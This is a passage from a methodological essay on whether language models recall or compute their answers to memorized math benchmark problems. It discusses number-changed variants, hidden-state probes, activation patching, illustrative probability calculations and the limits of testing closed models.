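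Fu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 159 of their geometry problems, using models that wrote out their steps. Google's Gemini 3 Pro changed the numbers, and people checked every edit. Accuracy did not change significantly, and the models almost never gave the original answers to the changed problems. Fu and colleagues call this strong evidence of "genuine reasoning". It is strong evidence that the models can solve the changed problems. They may well have computed the original answers too, but the results would be the same if they had recalled them.

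Only evidence from inside the model, collected while it answers the original problem, can show how it reached that answer. In the version with 26 rolls, a trace of 27 in the hidden states suggests recall and a trace of 29 suggests computation, but in the original problem both recall and computation lead to 27, so a trace of 27 can't distinguish them. Researchers therefore have to look for something that only computation needs, such as the subtotal of 42, and check whether the answer depends on it.

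*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that simple probes on addition problems could read both the answer a model was about to give and the correct one. Suppose the answer to a baker problem is 27, and changing the numbers makes it 29. If the model still answers 27 while a probe for the correct answer reads 29, the model may have computed the new answer and then given the stored one.

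No published study appears to have both changed the numbers and probed for intermediate values on the same memorized word problems. Methods for each exist, and researchers could combine them.

### Getting comparable direct answers

Researchers would first have to make sure that the models answer without writing out any working. Liu and colleagues closed an empty reasoning section and added a short opening phrase that left only the number to fill in. Shalev Merin showed the models four GSM8K training problems, each followed only by its answer, and then the test question and the word "Answer:". With either method, researchers should discard any response that contains working before the number.

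The amount of text between the question and the answer can also affect accuracy, even if that text contains no working. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer competition problems immediately. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included meaningless filler such as "Filler: 1 2 3 …" before the answer. The extra tokens apparently let the model do more computation. The original problem and its variants should therefore have exactly the same text around them and, if possible, the same number of tokens.

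With an open model, researchers don't need to draw ten samples and count how many are correct. The hidden states before the first digit of a direct answer depend only on the prompt, so they are the same in every sample. The model's output probabilities then give the chance of each answer directly. For a model that writes one digit at a time,

P(27) = P("2") × P("7" after "2") × P(stop after "27")

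This avoids the main weakness of the matching ratios Liu and colleagues report, which is that one accidental match in ten attempts was probably enough to count.

### Building variants for both tests

The variants should be about as hard as the original and have different answers. Changing only the last digit of 24 gives ten baker problems that start with 20 to 29 rolls and have answers from 23 to 32. Across these problems, the digit load that Długosz and colleagues used to control for larger numbers ranges from 3.73 to 3.89, and the original's is 3.81.

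Digit load does not capture every difference in difficulty. The original requires a carry in 24 + 18 and a borrow in 42 − 15. Among the variants, only those with 22, 23, 25 and 26 rolls require both. The variant with 20 rolls requires neither, so the model may solve it even if it could not have computed the original answer.

Li and colleagues built a problem set that could serve as a template for this step. They took 100 competition problems, including 30 from AIME 2026, and made three copies of each with "digit-preserving" number changes that alter the answer. They also paraphrased and translated the same problems. They drew 48 responses to each original and 16 to each changed copy, so each original has as many responses as its three changed copies combined. A model cannot solve the changed copies by recalling the published answer, but solving them does not show how it answered the original.

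For each variant, researchers should record whether the model gives the right answer, the original problem's answer, some other answer or none. The last category matters because an unfamiliar prompt can stop a model from answering. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples in their chain-of-thought tests, Llama 3 8B returned many empty answers.

The model's other wrong answers help show whether it gave the old answer by accident. With 22 rolls, the correct answer is 25, and the old answer of 27 is two too high. If the model is making small arithmetic errors, it should give 23 about as often as 27. If, across many variants, the old answer is much more common than other errors of the same size, memory is the more likely cause. Arithmetic errors are not perfectly symmetrical, so researchers should make the same comparison on fresh items.

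The variants can also serve as the problem families that minimal-pair probes need. Researchers would have to vary both numbers in the first sum to test for the subtotal and not just for copied digits.

For the baker problem, 20 to 29 rolls in the first batch and 10 to 19 in the second would give a grid of 100 problems. Seven of them have a subtotal of 42, including 24 + 18, 25 + 17 and 23 + 19. If the baker always sells 15 rolls, those seven also share the answer 27. Researchers should leave out the six copies when they count old answers, because 27 is correct there. They should also vary the number of rolls sold to separate the subtotal from the answer. For example, 25 + 17 − 13 has the same subtotal as the original but the answer 29.

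### Reading the original separately

A good average across a problem and its changed-number variants can hide recall on the original. Suppose the model computes the answers to nine variants but recalls the published answer to the original. If a probe finds the subtotal in all nine variants but not in the original, its 90% accuracy looks like evidence that the model computes answers to this problem. But the one failure is on the original, the benchmark item being tested for recall.

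The original should therefore not contribute to the average that researchers subtract from it. With h₀ as the hidden state for the original and h₁ to h₉ as those for the variants, they would calculate

d₀ = h₀ − (h₁ + h₂ + … + h₉) / 9

and apply to d₀ a probe trained on other problems. The probe should first be able to read the last digit of the 24 from the original. If it misses a number that is in the question, its failure to find 42 means very little.

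One probe reading that fails to detect computation is weak evidence that the model recalled the answer. A probe that is 90% accurate on computed items will miss about one in ten, and rerunning the model on the same prompt doesn't help because it produces the same hidden state. Paraphrases that keep the original numbers would give new hidden states to test, but a model that recognizes only the exact wording may recall the answer to the original and compute the answer to a paraphrase.

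Fresh items show how much it means when the probe fails to find a subtotal. They should match the original in the number of steps, digit load, carries and borrows, and in how often the model solves their variants. Researchers would build the same grid around each fresh item and treat one problem in the grid as the "original". The model cannot have recalled the answer to a fresh item, so if it solves most of the grid, it must be computing. The probe's failure to find the subtotal in the baker problem is unusual if it finds the subtotal in 95% of these computed items, but typical if it finds it in only 40%.

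### Changing the original run

A value that a probe can read doesn't necessarily affect the answer, so researchers also have to intervene on the hidden states. Replacing the states at "24" with those from the run with 26 rolls recreates the other prompt if the patch starts before the first layer and covers every layer, because the prompts differ nowhere else. The model will then answer 29, as it did before, even if it recalled 27 for the original, so this patch can't distinguish recall from computation.

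A patch in a later layer is more informative because the layers before it process the published question unchanged. In Shalev Merin's direct-answer experiments, patches as late as layer 22 of 28 still changed many answers.

If a patch at the right layer changes the answer to most of the fresh items but the model still answers 27 on the baker problem, the model probably had another source for that answer. The right layer may differ for word problems, so researchers would have to find it on the fresh items first. A changed answer on the baker problem would be harder to interpret, because retrieving the stored answer may also depend on the "24" at that stage. Changing the number could then stop the retrieval and leave the model to compute 29.

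Patching the subtotal avoids this problem because the 24 stays in place. If replacing the 42 with 44 changes the answer to 29, the original answer depended on the subtotal. But the patch may leave computed answers unchanged too, since the experiments on direct answers found no sub-answer that the model carried forward on its own.

Shalev Merin counts a value as used if patching it changes the answer at least 10 percentage points more often than patching random directions does, with a confidence interval above zero. A value counts as unused only if the upper limit of the interval is below 2%. Results in between are unclear, and a test is "unscorable" if even replacing the whole hidden state at that point doesn't change the answer.

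These rules are hard to apply to one item. The grid has 99 other problems to patch from. Even if none of the 99 patches into the original changed the answer, the true rate of changed answers could still be about 3%, which is too high to count the subtotal as unused. The patches are also not fully independent, because they all go into the same run.

Finally, researchers would repeat everything on planted items, whose answers they know the model has stored and recalls. They would then know how the tests behave both when a model computes (fresh items) and when it recalls (planted items). The detector that He and colleagues built could provide another signal if the researchers measured its error rates on both groups.

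### What each combination of results means

The table applies only when the model answered the original correctly. "Similar items" are the matched fresh items and the variants of the original that the model solves.

| Most common answer to the variants | Original answer depends on the subtotal | Original answer does not depend on it, but answers to similar items do | Test detects no dependence on similar items either |
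|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer | Cannot tell; the model may use both routes | Recalled | Probably recalled |
| Right answer | Computed | Probably recalled | Cannot tell |
| Other wrong answers | Probably computed | Recalled or guessed | Cannot tell |

The middle row covers models that answer both versions correctly. Behaviour is the same in all three cells, so the verdict depends only on what happens inside the model.

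The comparison with similar items also accounts for models that use a different method. A model that first subtracts 15 from 24 and then adds 18 never computes 42. It will probably use the same method on the variants, so the test will detect no dependence on 42 there either, and the result belongs in the last column. "Probably recalled" would be wrong only if the model used a different method for the original than for almost identical problems.

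Many real items won't match any single row. A model might give the old answer to a third of the variants, the right answer to another third and various wrong answers to the rest. For these items, probabilities are more useful than fixed categories.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before any test, the probability that the model recalled a given answer is 0.20. When researchers change a number, the old answer returns for 70% of recalled items and, by accident, for 5% of computed ones. If it returns for the baker problem, the probability of recall is

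(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.14 / 0.18 = 0.78

Next, a probe looks for the subtotal in the original run and does not find it. Suppose this happens with 90% of recalled items but also with 60% of computed ones, because the probe is weak. The probability rises only slightly:

(0.14 × 0.90) / (0.14 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.60) = 0.126 / 0.150 = 0.84

If the probe missed only 5% of computed items, the same result would raise the probability to 0.98. The next table also gives the figures for an item on which the model does not repeat the old answer.

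| Result of changing a number | Probability of recall without a probe | Weak probe finds no subtotal | Accurate probe finds no subtotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer returns | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Old answer does not return | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.59 |

An accurate probe makes the most difference in the second row. Based on behaviour alone, the model almost certainly computed the answer, but when an accurate probe finds no subtotal, recall becomes slightly more likely than not. A weak probe hardly changes the probabilities in either row.

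The calculation assumes that the two tests are independent once we know whether the model recalled or computed the answer, which may well be false. A model that computes poorly is more likely to give the old answer by accident, and its hidden states may also represent the subtotal less clearly. In the extreme case, the weak probe would find no subtotal in any computed item whose old answer returned. Finding no subtotal would then lower the probability of recall from 0.78 to 0.76, even though it appeared to support recall.

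Variants of the same item are not independent either, because a model that makes a mistake on one variant will often make the same mistake on the next. Treating a second old answer as new evidence of equal strength would ignore this and raise the probability from 0.78 to 0.98. It is safer to treat the share of old answers across all the variants as a single result, and to measure how common that share is among planted items and among fresh ones.

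The starting probability also matters. With 0.05 instead of 0.20, a returned old answer would raise the probability of recall to only 0.42.

### What published studies have combined

Liu and colleagues had most of what a simple version of this test requires. They changed numbers and used the logit lens on the same models and benchmark, but analysed the two sets of results separately. The study reports matching ratios for whole groups of problems and compares logit-lens curves between languages and model sizes. It does not show whether the right answer appeared earlier in the logit lens for problems where the model gave the old answer after the numbers changed.

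In the larger models, evidence for the right answer built up earlier and more steadily across the layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models make better use of a shared, largely language-independent representation, but larger models may also have stored more answers, which could produce the same pattern. A first check would be to split the solved problems by whether the model still gave the old answer after the numbers changed, and draw a separate curve for each group. The groups would have to be equally difficult, since an answer to an easy problem may also appear early.

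Applying the logit lens to the changed problems as well could have tracked both the old and the new answer, provided they had different first digits. For example, if the baker starts with 28 rolls, the new answer is 31, so the lens could distinguish a remembered "2" from a computed "3". If the lens showed "2" in earlier layers and "3" in later ones, the "2" could be a trace of the stored answer, even though the model ended up computing the new one.

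Yan and colleagues come closest to a verdict on individual items, although the models they tested wrote out their steps. They combined truncated questions, patching, the logit lens and a probe whose score determined, for each question, whether selected MLP units were turned down. They set the probe's threshold so that only 1% of control prompts would exceed it. They argue that if a correct answer disappears only under the intervention, the model depended on a shortcut.

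By this standard, the 19 MATH-500 answers that the model lost depended on a shortcut, although the intervention may simply have damaged its arithmetic. To separate these explanations, researchers could change the numbers in the 19 problems and turn down the same units regardless of the probe's score. If the model still solved the variants but not the originals, the intervention would have removed something specific to the published problems. If it failed both, the intervention would probably have damaged its ability to solve such problems. Yan and colleagues did not test such variants.

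Shalev Merin did not test items that a model had demonstrably memorized. Xie and colleagues used known training items but labelled each puzzle only by the model's behaviour, so they cannot identify a recalled answer when the model also solves the changed version.

The GSM-Symbolic templates would be a good place to start, particularly with Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral-7B. Długosz and colleagues suspected both models of repeating learned patterns, and both are open, so researchers can read their hidden states. Researchers would first have to repeat the behavioural tests with direct answers, since the existing results come from models that wrote out their steps. They could then select templates where a model solves the original but fails nearly all the variants, and others where it solves the original and the variants.

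### Closed models

Outside researchers cannot read or patch the hidden states of most leading commercial models, so they can test only behaviour. Two studies by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, show the value and limits of such tests. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* had models answer easy competition problems immediately, without a chain of thought (CoT). It estimated the human solving time at which a model gets only half the problems right. The human times were Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of how long a median AIME participant would need.

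Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* followed this measure over time on a wider range of questions. The task length that models could handle without written steps doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. On whether this could reflect memorization, Redwood Research says that some questions test factual recall, so the benchmarks do not measure reasoning alone. It still expects the overall result to track reasoning well because many questions depend heavily on it. That is plausible for the trend, but it does not show how a model answered any particular question.

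Outsiders can still test closed models by changing the numbers, counting how often the model gives the old answer, cutting questions short and comparing the results with those on fresh items. They could also test whether filler text helps less on published problems than on equally difficult new ones. It might, if the model recalls the published answers and needs no extra room to compute. Nobody has shown that this test works, and filler might also help recall.

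These tests can give strong evidence that a model recalled an answer, for example when it gives the old answer on many variants but almost never on fresh items. They cannot rule out recall when the model answers both versions correctly. In the illustrative calculation, outsiders would be left with an estimate of 0.78 or 0.07.

Developers can go further with their own models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety, describes experiments with several methods for examining a model's internals, including attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a model contribute to an output. Anthropic used these methods to assess the model's alignment, not to look for recalled benchmark answers. But a developer with such tools could run the internal tests on families of problems that outside researchers prepared, and publish the results for each item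 without releasing the model's weights.
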